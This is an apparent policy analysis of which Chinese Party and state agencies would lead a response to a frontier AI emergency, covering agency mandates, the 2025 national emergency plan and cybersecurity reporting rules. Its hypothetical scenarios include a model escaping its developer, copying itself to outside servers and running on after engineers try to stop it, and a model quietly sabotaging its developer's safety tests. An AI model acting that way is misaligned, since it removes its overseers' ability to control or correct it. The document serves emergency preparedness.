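# Which Chinese agencies would lead a response to a frontier AI emergency

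## China's AI agencies, Party commissions and the meaning of a frontier AI emergency

Several bodies of the Chinese government and the Communist Party share responsibility for artificial intelligence, and none is in charge of all of it. An internet regulator registers chatbots before the public can use them, an industry ministry oversees telecoms and software, the police and the intelligence service watch for crime and espionage, and a state planner steers much of the money and computing power. This overlap mostly makes policy slow and negotiated in ordinary times, but in an emergency it would leave unclear who gives the orders.

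A frontier AI emergency is a sudden event in which a highly capable AI system causes, or is about to cause, harm on the scale of a major disaster. The definition includes imminent harm because the most useful time to act may be before anyone is hurt. It excludes slow harms, such as job losses or a gradual rise in false news, which governments can handle through ordinary lawmaking. It also excludes chatbots producing politically forbidden text, the kind of incident that has worried Chinese regulators most in the past.

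Three examples illustrate most of what "frontier AI emergency" means here. In the first, an AI system attacks a power grid and blacks out a region, with its human operators doing little more than choosing the target. In the second, a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after engineers try to stop it. In the third, a small group uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen, and people start to fall ill.

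### Party and state

China has two parallel hierarchies. On the state side, Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, with the ministries below it. On the Party side, Xi Jinping leads the Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of the most senior leaders, with the larger Politburo below it. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through the Party committees inside state organisations.

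Party commissions are one of the main ways it does so. A commission is a standing body of senior leaders that sets policy for a field, such as cyberspace or science, and outranks the ministries that work in it. Its members all have other jobs, so an agency serves as the commission's office, doing its daily work and drawing authority from it.

Party commissions rarely work out the details of policy. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies at the bottom of Sheehan's chart, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. The long record of Chinese AI rules is therefore a fairly good guide to which agency writes regulations, but it reveals little about how the leaders above those agencies would behave in a crisis.

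The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest case of Party and state in one body. It regulates the internet, data and AI, and it is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Translators at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe "Cyberspace Administration" as the public, regulatory name of the commission's office. Its leaders hold appointments on both the state and Party sides. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC, on the same day that it appointed a vice minister of industry, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). The director, Zhuang Rongwen, holds one state title and one Party title, and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. All three titles appear above his article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* ("Serving the country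 and the people through better governance of the online environment") (Zhuang (庄), 2026), which the CAC posted on 1 December 2026.

Xi used to chair the cyberspace commission, but Sheehan reports that Cai Qi now does. Cai ranks fifth in the Party and also holds a post in the Central National Security Commission, the Party's top security body. Ma (2026) calls him Xi's "chief of staff" in *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*. Through Cai, the cyberspace regulator has more direct access to Xi than most Chinese regulators do.

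The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has had a similar double role since a 2023 reorganisation, when it also became the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks just below Cai, chairs that commission.

### The rule of rank

Every public body in China has a rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. Ministries and provincial governments have the same rank, so the industry ministry and the police ministry cannot instruct each other or a province. Scholars disagree about how badly this fragments authority, but the rule itself is well established.

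Its effects are visible in AI policy. The foreign ministry speaks for China in AI talks but lacks the technical capacity, budget and rank to direct the agencies that manage AI at home, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 study of the agencies on the American and Chinese sides of the planned AI dialogue. According to the same study, the commerce ministry opens sensitive cases, and the state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), can then intervene from above. Yet both are State Council departments with heads of ministerial grade, so informal weight evidently counts as well as formal rank. The NDRC is involved in large investments and has close ties to several top leaders, and Sheehan draws both it and the CAC slightly above their peers.

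When several agencies of equal rank share responsibility for a problem, a superior usually names a lead agency (牵头单位), which directs the task while the others assist, or takes over. The superior can take over personally or through a leading group, a body of senior leaders that can direct several ministries at once. Naming a lead agency is the weaker remedy. The lead can call meetings, set deadlines and draft the plan, but if a ministry of the same rank delays, the lead has to appeal to someone above them both.

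Routine AI regulation works by agreement among equals. The CAC writes most of the rules, the industry ministry co-signs them, and since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed as the second signatory on the important ones. This is workable over months of drafting but would be much less so in an emergency that required a decision within a few hours.

In disaster management, the minister gets around the rule by holding a second post. On 23 October 2026 Zhang Chengzhong, the minister of emergency management, held a video meeting on safety across the country, according to the *Legal Daily* (法治日报) report *国务院安委办、应急管理部视频调度近期安全防范工作* (2026). His instructions covered mines, chemical plants, fishing boats, building sites, road traffic, railways, aviation and power supply, and several of those fields belong to other ministries. Zhang could give instructions in those fields because he was also speaking as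 deputy head of the State Council's Work Safety Commission, whose office convened the meeting together with his ministry. A minister running the response to an AI emergency would need a similar post, or a superior willing to give the orders.

Which superior depends on who is quarrelling. Xi has spread the AI portfolio among several senior leaders and kept it out of any single chain of command, Asia Society argues:

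- Cai Qi sits above the cyberspace system.
- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, has economic planning and technology.
- Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, has industry.
- He Lifeng, also a vice premier, has finance and the trade talks with the United States.

The premier can settle a dispute between the industry ministry and the NDRC, since all three belong to the State Council. It is less clear who would settle a dispute between the industry ministry and the CAC, because the CAC reports up to Cai, who does not work under the premier. Cai outranks Zhang Guoqing, which might be enough to settle a dispute over a network matter. If it were not, Xi would be the first person clearly above both reporting lines. This is an inference from the organisation chart, and informal ties could easily matter more.

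### Seven agencies

Seven bodies would have some claim to act in a frontier AI emergency. The actions in the last column of the table are inferences from each body's mandate, not statutory powers.

| Agency | What it controls | Who stands above it | What it could do in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data, registration of AI services | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi | Order an AI service or app offline |
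| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecoms, software, manufacturing | State Council; Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Have telecoms operators cut or limit connections |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Policing, cybercrime, security of company networks | State Council; the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Enter premises, seize servers, make arrests |
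| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and counter-intelligence | State Council; the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Trace a foreign attacker, detain suspected spies |
| Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) | Natural disasters and industrial accidents | State Council | Move rescue teams and relief supplies |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research policy and funding | Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang | Bring in scientists and advise the leadership |
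| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure | State Council; Ding Xuexiang | Call ministries together, redirect money and computing capacity |

The CAC has the most direct control over AI companies. According to Asia Society, developers of large language models must pass its security assessments, and its registration system is the main control on which generative AI services reach the public. The CAC can presumably also block a service it has approved. Two technical bodies work under it: CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, and TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards. For years the CAC focused mainly on the content models might produce. Sheehan finds that over roughly the past two years it has widened its attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and loss of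 control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer or operator cannot direct or stop. Zhuang likewise writes that oversight has expanded from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents.

MIIT works more directly with the technology. It oversees the telecoms operators, and research institutes under it test and certify AI products. As of December 2026, however, it has no minister. A presidential order removed Li Lecheng on 6 November, and the text on the state portal China.org.cn (中国网), *中华人民共和国主席令（第九十一号）* (2026), names no successor. A vacancy can weaken a ministry's position when agencies of equal rank negotiate over who leads, even if the ministry's work continues.

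The MPS is the national police. Its 11th Bureau, the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, supervises how companies secure their networks, under a scheme that grades each system by its importance. Of the seven agencies, the MPS is the most obviously equipped to enter a data centre and seize hardware. It also has a role in protecting critical information infrastructure, the networks whose failure would seriously harm the country, and this work overlaps with the CAC's.

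The MSS is less visible. Besides intelligence and counterintelligence, it takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, according to Sheehan. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, called in September for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He presumably thinks that China does not have such a system yet.

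The MEM, created in 2018, handles physical disasters, though its name might make it the first agency a newcomer would look for. Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to build stronger emergency response system* (2026) summarised its vice minister's plans for the five years to 2030 as covering natural disasters and workplace safety, with AI helping to develop rescue equipment. At the time of the October video meeting, the ministry was searching for survivors of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Tibet and finding people warm shelter. Zhang Chengzhong was still minister on 2 December, when Yicai (第一财经) reported on his visit to Shenzhen in *应急管理部部长张成中在广东调研应急管理工作* (2026). The Party had expelled his predecessor, Wang Xiangxi, in September for serious violations of discipline and law, according to *应急管理部：坚决拥护党中央决定* (2026) in the *Beijing News* (新京报).

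The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), led by Yin Hejun, plans and funds research. Yin also directs the office of the science and technology commission, so the leadership listens to the ministry on where AI is heading. MOST has little to do with day-to-day regulation and no obvious means of stopping a running system. In a crisis, it would most likely contribute people who understand the technology.

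The NDRC, led by Zheng Shanjie, writes the economic plans and shapes the construction of computing centres. It reportedly also coordinates AI policy among the ministries, though nobody has published the terms of that role. Asia Society notes that the NDRC is not primarily a technical agency and that its AI work centres on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of frontier models.

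Agencies need higher approval to use some of these measures. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, but only if the State Council decides on or approves them. MIIT could therefore carry out a regional cut-off but could not order one itself. The table excludes the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission and have their own units for tracking commercial AI.

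The lead agency on AI policy has also changed over time, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. MOST coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, and the CAC played only a marginal part. From 2020 the leadership turned against the big technology companies, and the CAC came out ahead in what Singer and Sheehan call fierce competition among agencies. By then hundreds of millions of people were getting their news and entertainment from recommendation algorithms, which made AI a question of information control. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leaders worried about falling behind the United States and gave the NDRC a larger role.

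These changes all happened in peacetime, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. But each time, the lead went to the agency that suited the leadership's main concern at the time. If that pattern holds, the choice of lead in an emergency could depend a good deal on whether the event looks like a cyberattack, a crime, a foreign plot or a disease outbreak in its first hours. The CAC does keep one advantage from its years in the lead. Singer and Sheehan point out that running the algorithm registry taught its officials how to deal with AI companies and which interventions are technically feasible.

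### Detection, escalation and coordination

Responding to a frontier AI emergency involves three jobs that may fall to different bodies. Detection is finding out that something is wrong. Escalation is reporting it to someone with the authority to act. Coordination is directing several agencies during the event.

Detection depends on access and technical skill. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the American and Chinese systems, where powerful agencies often cannot test models and the people who know most about testing often have little power. China has capable testing groups, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under MIIT. They do not appear to work inside the leading Chinese AI companies as closely as American government testers do inside American ones. They also appear to lack the links with the police that would let them test models under controlled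 or classified conditions. If so, a developer's own engineers would probably be the first to notice its model slipping out of control, and the government would learn of it when the company chose to report it or when the damage became visible.

China has several channels for escalating an AI emergency to its top leaders. Asia Society expects AI threat assessments from the CAC to reach them quickly because Cai Qi sits above the cyberspace system. This prediction is plausible, but it is based on the hierarchy and not on any observed case. The police, state security and the armed forces have their own routes. The leaders could therefore receive reports of a single event through three or four channels, each worded differently and naming different suspects, and would have to work out that the reports concerned the same event.

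Coordination depends on rank, and even the CAC seems to need help with it. Zhuang writes that problems touching several departments now require closer joint work, and he asks for standing arrangements to share information, assess and handle cases together, and enforce the law jointly. The CAC would have less reason to ask for these if it could simply instruct the other departments. Zhuang is writing about everyday work on rumours, fraud and misused AI, which involves far less pressure than an emergency.

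An agency can be strong in one of the three jobs and nearly useless in another. The state security ministry might be the first to learn that a foreign group had stolen a dangerous model, but it might prefer to keep the theft secret while it investigated. The emergency ministry has the most practice at moving people and supplies into a disaster area, but it has no evident way of telling whether an AI system caused the disaster.

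## The 2025 national emergency plan and the Ministry of Emergency Management

The National Emergency Response Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案) contains China's most general rules on who commands in an emergency. Xinhua published its main contents on 25 February 2025. The plan covers floods, factory explosions, epidemics and terrorism, and it mentions AI once. It replaced a 2005 plan that the State Council had put into force alone. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the new plan together, and a Peking University newsletter on city governance noted in April 2025 that this raised its rank. The joint signature matters for AI because the CAC answers to both the Party and the State Council.

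### The passage on AI security

AI appears in the plan's section on monitoring, which requires localities and "relevant departments" to improve their monitoring of a long list of hazards. The list includes weather, water, earthquakes, key infrastructure, infectious diseases, crop pests, food safety, unusual movements in finance and network data security. It ends with 人工智能安全, which can mean either "AI security" or "AI safety" because Chinese uses the same word for security and safety. Officials must share the information they collect, look for early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures.

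The passage names no department for AI or for any other hazard. For most of the others, such as earthquakes, it is obvious which body is responsible for monitoring. For AI, at least three agencies (the CAC, the industry ministry and the police) could each reasonably think the job was theirs, or assume that another agency was doing it.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, read the passage as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning harm on the scale of a major natural disaster. That may be right, but the list is weak evidence for it because it also includes crop pests and unsafe food, and most cases of either are small. The passage does show that the drafters expected AI to cause emergencies.

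### Who gives the orders

The Party centre and the State Council make the decisions in an "especially major" (特别重大) emergency, the most serious of the plan's four grades. They can set up a national command headquarters, choose a senior leader to run it and staff it with officials from the Party, the ministries, the armed forces and the affected provinces. They can also send a work team or a forward headquarters to the scene. The plan does not specify who the leader should be. In an AI emergency it could be Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang, Zhang Guoqing or someone else, and the choice would probably matter more than anything in the plan.

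Below that level, the plan gives five departments a field each:

- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) handles major public security incidents.
- The National Health Commission handles health emergencies.
- The Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) handles natural disasters and workplace accidents.
- The Ministry of Ecology and Environment handles pollution emergencies.
- The CAC, under its Party title, handles incidents of cybersecurity, network data security and information security.

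In these assignments, the departments "coordinate", "organise" and "guide", and each does the coordinating work for the national headquarters in its field. The plan mostly uses the word "command" (指挥) for Party committees, governments and the headquarters themselves. A lead department can therefore influence what information and options those in command consider, but it cannot bind another ministry of its own rank.

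The published text gives the industry ministry and the state planner supporting roles. The industry ministry keeps emergency communications working, and the state planner shares responsibility for emergency power with the energy regulator and State Grid, the main grid company. The text does not mention the Ministry of State Security or the Ministry of Science and Technology.

Local governments respond first. County leaders command the response to an ordinary incident, and city leaders command the response to a larger one. For "major" and "especially major" emergencies, command in principle goes to the Party committee and government of the province where the event happens. If an emergency crosses jurisdictions, the local governments respond jointly or the higher authority they share takes over. If an emergency exceeds local capacity, the next level up gives support or takes command, and a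 national headquarters can step in "when necessary".

This is sensible for an earthquake, but an AI emergency may not have a single location. Suppose a company in Hangzhou loses control of a model running in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the model disrupts hospitals in Guangdong. Each of the three provinces could claim jurisdiction or, more likely, hope that it fell to one of the others. Their only common superior is the central government, so in principle the case should reach Beijing quickly, but someone in one of the provinces would first have to work out that the three problems were connected.

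A province would also have trouble giving orders to centrally run bodies in its area. One listed task of a national headquarters is to manage relations between local governments and these bodies, which presumably include the local branches of State Grid and the big telecoms operators. An AI emergency could require cutting power to a data centre or blocking its traffic, so a national headquarters might be needed even when the damage was still confined to one province.

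Two clauses in the plan would help with a fast and unfamiliar event. Officials must immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the threshold for its grade. They must also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and unusual. These clauses suit an escaped model well because it might do no visible harm on its first day, but they depend on a local official recognising the danger. The plan lets headquarters bring in outside experts, but a county office may have to forward the report before any expert sees it.

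Under the plan, the first report of an AI emergency could go to several local bodies, including the government, the cyberspace office and the police. The organisation where the incident occurs has to inform the local Party committee, the local government or one of its departments. Anyone else who learns of an emergency should call 110, the police number, or use another channel.

### The four types of emergency

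The plan and the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, both sort emergencies into four types. The law's definition of an emergency includes sudden events that "may cause" serious harm to society, so an AI system that is about to cause such harm counts. The fourth type, 社会安全事件, literally means "social security events", but Gong (2025), in *China's 4-tier emergency response system*, translates it as "public security events", which avoids confusion with pensions.

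The last column of the table is an inference from the plan's definitions.

| Type | Examples in the plan | Coordinating department | AI emergency that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Floods, earthquakes, forest fires | MEM | Almost none, except as a knock-on effect |
| Accidents (workplace) | Mine and factory accidents | MEM | An AI control system causes a chemical explosion |
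| Accidents (digital) | Cybersecurity, data and information security incidents | CAC | A model escapes and copies itself to other servers |
| Public health events | Epidemics, unexplained illness, mass poisoning | National Health Commission | An outbreak of a pathogen made with AI help |
| Public security events | Crime, terrorism, financial and foreign-related incidents | MPS | A group uses AI to black out a region |

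The plan does not list AI among its examples of any of the four types of emergency, but it introduces each list with "mainly includes", so AI is not excluded.

A loss of control fits best as a digital accident under the CAC. A model that copies itself onto other people's servers has broken into them, whatever the reason, and a break-in is a cybersecurity incident. The category fits less well if the model never leaves its developer's systems. A model that quietly sabotages its developer's research or safety tests may not breach any network, and officials might treat it as the company's internal problem until something worse happened. The CAC also has no rescue teams, so it would need help from other agencies as soon as people were hurt.

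The MPS has a stronger claim to lead the response when there is a human culprit. If a criminal group picks a power grid as a target and an AI system plans and carries out the attack, the case is a crime and perhaps terrorism, and both are police work. The claim is much weaker if the model acted on its own, since there may be nobody to arrest. Investigators may not know for days whether a person gave the order.

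Putting an event under the police would also change the procedure. The plan's four grades of severity cover natural disasters, accidents and public health events, while separate rules set the grades for public security events. The plan's instructions for issuing colour-coded public warnings also mention only the other three types. The public might well get less warning of an AI attack if the authorities treated it as a security case rather than an accident.

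The health authorities would almost certainly lead the response to an engineered disease, at least at first. The Public Health Emergency Response Law, which the legislature passed in September 2025, defines public health emergencies by the harm to people's health. It covers major outbreaks and clusters of unexplained illness, so the response could begin before doctors had shown that AI was involved or that anyone had made the pathogen on purpose. The National Health Commission and the disease control authorities set the severity grades. This is probably the clearest of the assignments, but it does not cover the AI model. The health commission has no evident power to take a model offline, and another group could use the model again while it stayed available. The police and the CAC would have to run a second operation alongside the medical one.

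The MEM would have the strongest case for leading the response if the emergency were a workplace accident. If an AI agent running a chemical plant opened the wrong valve and caused an explosion, the ministry would send firefighters and investigate, as it does after other explosions. It might treat the AI as ordinary faulty equipment. That would be a mistake if the same model were running two hundred other plants, because the danger would then lie in the model, and the CAC or the industry ministry would be better placed to deal with it.

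The natural disaster category fits an AI emergency least well. An AI attack on a dam could cause a flood, and the MEM would then organise the evacuation, but it would not make sense to ask it to find the attacker.

Many AI emergencies would fit several types at once. A blackout caused by an AI system would be an infrastructure failure, a cybersecurity incident and quite possibly a crime. The plan recognises that the types overlap and trigger each other, and it tells officials to analyse each case and coordinate the response. It does not name an official who decides the type. Once the Party centre forms a headquarters under a senior leader, the type matters less, because that leader can direct all the departments. It matters most in the hours before then, and it probably also affects which department does the headquarters' staff work.

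### What the emergency ministry commands

The MEM has a national fire and rescue force under it, which China formed from the firefighting units of the police and the forest units of the armed police when it created the ministry in 2018. The State Council's emergency-system plan for 2021–2025 describes that force as the main one in a rescue, with specialist teams, the military and volunteers in support.

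China's emergency response can move quickly. When a magnitude 6.8 earthquake hit Dingri county in Tibet in January 2025, soldiers and firefighters were breaking into collapsed buildings within half an hour, and the first relief supplies from the central government arrived that evening, according to Liu and Wang (刘温馨, 王浩) (2026), in *筑牢安全防线 守护万家灯火*. An AI emergency that destroyed buildings or forced people from their homes would need the same rapid rescue and relief, whoever was in charge of the digital response.

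The ministry also oversees the system of emergency plans. The State Council's General Office did this until 2018, according to a ministry official interviewed about the 2024 rules on emergency plans. A department that writes a national plan for its own field has to consult the MEM before seeking approval, so that the plans are consistent with each other. The MEM would therefore see any draft plan for AI emergencies and could object if it conflicted with existing plans. This gives the ministry useful influence before an emergency, but no command over the agencies that would carry out the plan.

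The MEM has no visible role in stopping an AI system. The national plan gives it no authority over AI developers, cloud companies or networks, and it does not seem to be seeking any. Its priorities for 2026 were natural disasters, workplace safety, disaster warnings, grassroots emergency work and fire safety (Huang, 2026, *应急管理部:2026年将重点聚焦自然灾害防治等*). In June, the State Council released a plan for the emergency response system for 2026-2030. Xinhua's summary, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), does not mention emergencies caused by AI either.

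The ministry's published AI work is largely about using AI to manage disasters other than AI emergencies. In March 2025 it launched its main product, a language model called Jiu'an (久安, "lasting safety"), which it built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to China Daily (2025). Wei Pingyan, head of the ministry's technology department, called Jiu'an the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters (Jiang, 2025, *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*).

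The ministry's data centre and Baidu released a second version of Jiu'an that December. Du (2025) reports in *应急管理“久安”大模型2.0升级多项核心能力* that they trained it on more than 5.1 million specialist documents covering six settings, including hazardous chemicals, forest fires and mines. It can reportedly search tens of thousands of video feeds and find a flooded spot within 30 seconds.

None of this would help the ministry judge whether a frontier model was deceiving its operators or copying itself. It does mean the ministry has staff who use AI every day, which is somewhat useful. Using AI could also become a weakness, because if an emergency involved a DeepSeek model, the ministry would have to check quickly whether its own command software had the same fault.

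### A political mandate and no AI plan

In April 2025, two months after AI was added to the national emergency plan, Xi Jinping used a Politburo study session to call on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" (translation by Zhang and colleagues) to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xi's instructions at such sessions carry great weight, and officials are expected to act on them, but the quoted passage does not specify which officials should do so.

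The State Council's information office followed on 12 May with a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (新时代的中国国家安全). It promises "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for emerging technologies such as AI. The paper places AI within national security, and one of its section headings calls for putting political security first. That could favour the CAC and the security services over the emergency ministry, though it is weak evidence of who would lead.

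Xi's wording then appeared in the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature published in March 2026. The plan calls for safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Five-Year Plan's only concrete examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, rather than emergencies such as a blackout or an engineered disease. The state planner's annual report, from the same meetings, called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks.

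That month Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made a more specific proposal in the *People's Daily* for an AI security emergency mechanism that would include several departments and hold regular drills. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) dates the article to 11 March. His proposal suggests that no working mechanism of this kind existed yet.

A national special plan (专项应急预案) would be the natural way to settle which agencies would lead. It would apply the general plan to AI emergencies, spell out each department's duties, and set the conditions that trigger each level of national response. No such plan appears to be public as of December 2026. The closest document on AI itself is an emergency guide for generative AI services, issued by the standards committee TC260. The guide mainly advises the companies that run these services.

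China may already have a plan for AI attacks that outsiders have not seen. The authorities published only the main contents of the national plan, and a plan for AI attacks could easily be secret. The government may also be preparing one. In March 2026, Shanghai's emergency management bureau told city departments that a new national round of writing and revising emergency plans had fully begun. It asked them to adjust their own plans as the national ones changed, but its notice does not mention AI.

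Until China issues an emergency plan for AI, officials would probably start from the special plan for cybersecurity incidents, because the national plan already assigns those incidents to the CAC. They would then apply the cybersecurity plan's severity grades and triggers to a kind of event that its drafters may not have had in mind.

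## Cybersecurity incident rules led by the Cyberspace Administration and the police

The special plan for cybersecurity is the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Response Plan (国家网络安全事件应急预案), which the CAC issued in 2017 under its Party title. Since November 2025, separate rules have set how quickly organisations must report incidents, and to whom. Together they form the most developed chain of command available for an AI emergency, although their drafters seem to have had hacking, ransomware and equipment failures in mind.

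### Who declares each level of response

The 2017 plan sorts incidents into six categories and sets four levels of warning and response, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). The top level covers incidents that could affect social stability by disabling important information systems or causing the loss of sensitive state information, according to Digital Watch's *China introduces emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents*.

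The plan sets up a National Cybersecurity Emergency Office (国家网络安全应急办公室) inside the CAC. The CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局) does the office's work. If an AI emergency were reported as a cybersecurity incident, this bureau's officials would probably be the first in Beijing responsible for coordinating other agencies. Each ministry involved gives the office a liaison, usually a bureau director, who can quickly find out what the ministry knows but cannot commit it to much without asking the minister.

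| Response level | Grade of incident | Who starts the response | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Especially major | No named official; the emergency office would probably propose it | A national headquarters |
| II | Major | The affected province or central department | That province or department, which keeps the emergency office informed |
| III and IV | Relatively significant; general | The affected locality or department | The same body, under its own plan |

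Level II has the same weakness as the general plan when an AI emergency crosses provincial borders. The emergency office could warn provinces and arrange technical help, but it would not command the response. If a model copied itself to servers in five provinces, each province could respond separately until officials in Beijing raised the response level.

One clause of the 2017 plan provides for a national headquarters "when necessary", while another treats it as part of any Level I response. The plan does not appear to say who approves the headquarters. In 2017 approval would presumably have come from the Party's leading group for cyberspace, which became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018, because the plan places the whole system under that group. The 2025 national plan reserves such decisions for the Party centre and the State Council, so today the CAC would most likely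 propose a headquarters and the top leaders would approve it, perhaps through Cai Qi. Once the headquarters exists, it must approve any end to the Level I response, on the emergency office's recommendation.

Local governments have written their own versions. Guangyuan, a city in Sichuan, keeps the four warning colours in its 2022 plan but has only three response levels. Cangxi, a county under Guangyuan, bases its 2023 plan on the principle that whoever supervises or operates a system is responsible for it. That principle suits a broken server at a county hospital, but it is less helpful if the operator has lost control of the system or nobody can tell who is operating it.

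### Whether the plan is still current

The 2017 plan still refers to the leading group by its old name, although the group became a commission in 2018. Cangxi was still citing the plan as a basis for local rules in 2023. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public replacement.

A revised cybersecurity plan may come out of the 2026 national round of plan-writing. For that round, Shanghai's emergency management bureau told departments to reassess every city-level special plan more than two years old and, in principle, to finish any revisions by the end of the year. If the central government is working to a similar schedule, the new cybersecurity plan could appear soon, and it would be an obvious place to add AI.

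A new plan could also be in force already without the public knowing. The CAC issued the 2017 plan on 10 January but did not release it until 27 June, according to Ning, Wu and colleagues, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. When the WannaCry ransomware attack, the largest cyber incident of that year, happened in May, officials therefore had a plan that outsiders had never seen.

### What CNCERT can see

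WannaCry also shows how the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, tracks a fast-spreading threat. The program locked the files on a computer, demanded 300 dollars and spread to other machines by itself. By noon on 13 May, the day after the outbreak began, CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks across China and nearly 10,000 infected machines. By 14 May it put the number of infected machines at about 35,000. Yan Hanbing, then a deputy head of operations at CNCERT, gave the figures on the state television programme *Focus Interview* (焦点访谈) that September.

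A 2018 reorganisation transferred the centre that runs CNCERT from the industry ministry to the CAC. In an emergency, CNCERT mainly monitors networks, analyses the attack and supports the organisations fighting it. It cannot give orders to ministries or companies, so its influence depends on the CAC acting on its findings.

An escaped AI model's intrusions might be much harder to count than WannaCry's. WannaCry repeatedly used the same software flaw and displayed a red screen on infected computers. A capable model could vary its methods, use stolen passwords and try to look like an ordinary user. CNCERT might then see many small intrusions with no obvious connection.

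CNCERT would probably see even less inside closed networks. WannaCry halted some internal networks at universities and government bodies. Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy told the same programme that these networks were vulnerable because they were cut off from the internet, which left many machines without current security updates. A power grid's control network is also closed, so the grid company's own engineers are more likely than CNCERT to notice an intruder there. Beijing would then depend on the company to report it.

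### The reporting deadlines

The Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one in China. The law firm Zhong Lun's guide, *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, takes this to cover a wide range of businesses, regardless of industry. An AI developer or cloud company would almost certainly count.

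The operator first grades its own incident, using guidelines attached to the measures, and must report it only if it falls in the top three grades. An incident at an ordinary company reaches the lowest of these three, "relatively significant", if, for example, it disrupts essential services for more than 100,000 people, exposes the personal information of more than a million people, or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly 700,000 dollars).

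The table gives the deadlines from the CAC's published Q&A on the measures. The measures call for reports as early as possible within these limits. A "protection department" is the regulator responsible for critical information infrastructure in its sector.

| Where the incident happens | First report | Latest time | Onward report if major or especially major | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
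| Critical information infrastructure | To the protection department and the police | 1 hour | Protection department to the CAC and the MPS | Half an hour after receipt |
| Central Party and state bodies and their affiliated units | To the body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office to the CAC, which then informs other departments | 1 hour after receipt |
| Any other network operator | To the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Provincial office to the CAC, and to other provincial departments at the same time | 1 hour after receipt |

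Any operator that suspects a crime must also report it to the police promptly. Han Kun (2026), another law firm, points to an older rule that gives victims of illegal intrusion 24 hours to tell the local police. Some sectors have stricter rules, such as the central bank's, which can shorten the first deadline to one hour. The industry ministry has its own channel for software vulnerabilities, and CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents* describes the ministry's own emergency plan for public networks.

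These reporting routes determine which agency hears of an incident first. A power grid operator or bank would notify the police in its first round of calls. An AI developer would usually notify a provincial cyberspace office first, unless its systems count as critical infrastructure. The CAC in Beijing might not hear for five hours, and the police might hear even later if the developer thought the incident was a technical fault rather than a crime.

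An operator that does not yet know the cause of an incident can first report only its name, the affected systems, the time and place, the type and grade of the incident, the harm so far and the steps it has taken. This is sensible for AI, where finding the cause could take days. Later details include possible attackers, the route they took and the weaknesses they used, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. The procedures do not require operators to say whether an AI system was involved, so the CAC might receive a complete and timely report of an AI emergency that did not mention AI.

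People can report incidents through the national reporting page on CNCERT's website, by email to a CNCERT address, or by the 12387 hotline, fax or WeChat. The measures encourage individuals and outside organisations to report serious incidents, so in theory a worried engineer at an AI company could go straight to the authorities, though it is unclear how many would do so against their employer's wishes.

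Operators have some reason to report honestly. The authorities punish late reporting, false reporting and concealment more heavily if serious harm follows, and can reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. But the operator still grades the incident, so a company that fears bad publicity can call it "general" and tell nobody, at least until the damage becomes too large to hide.

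### An AI agent in a power grid

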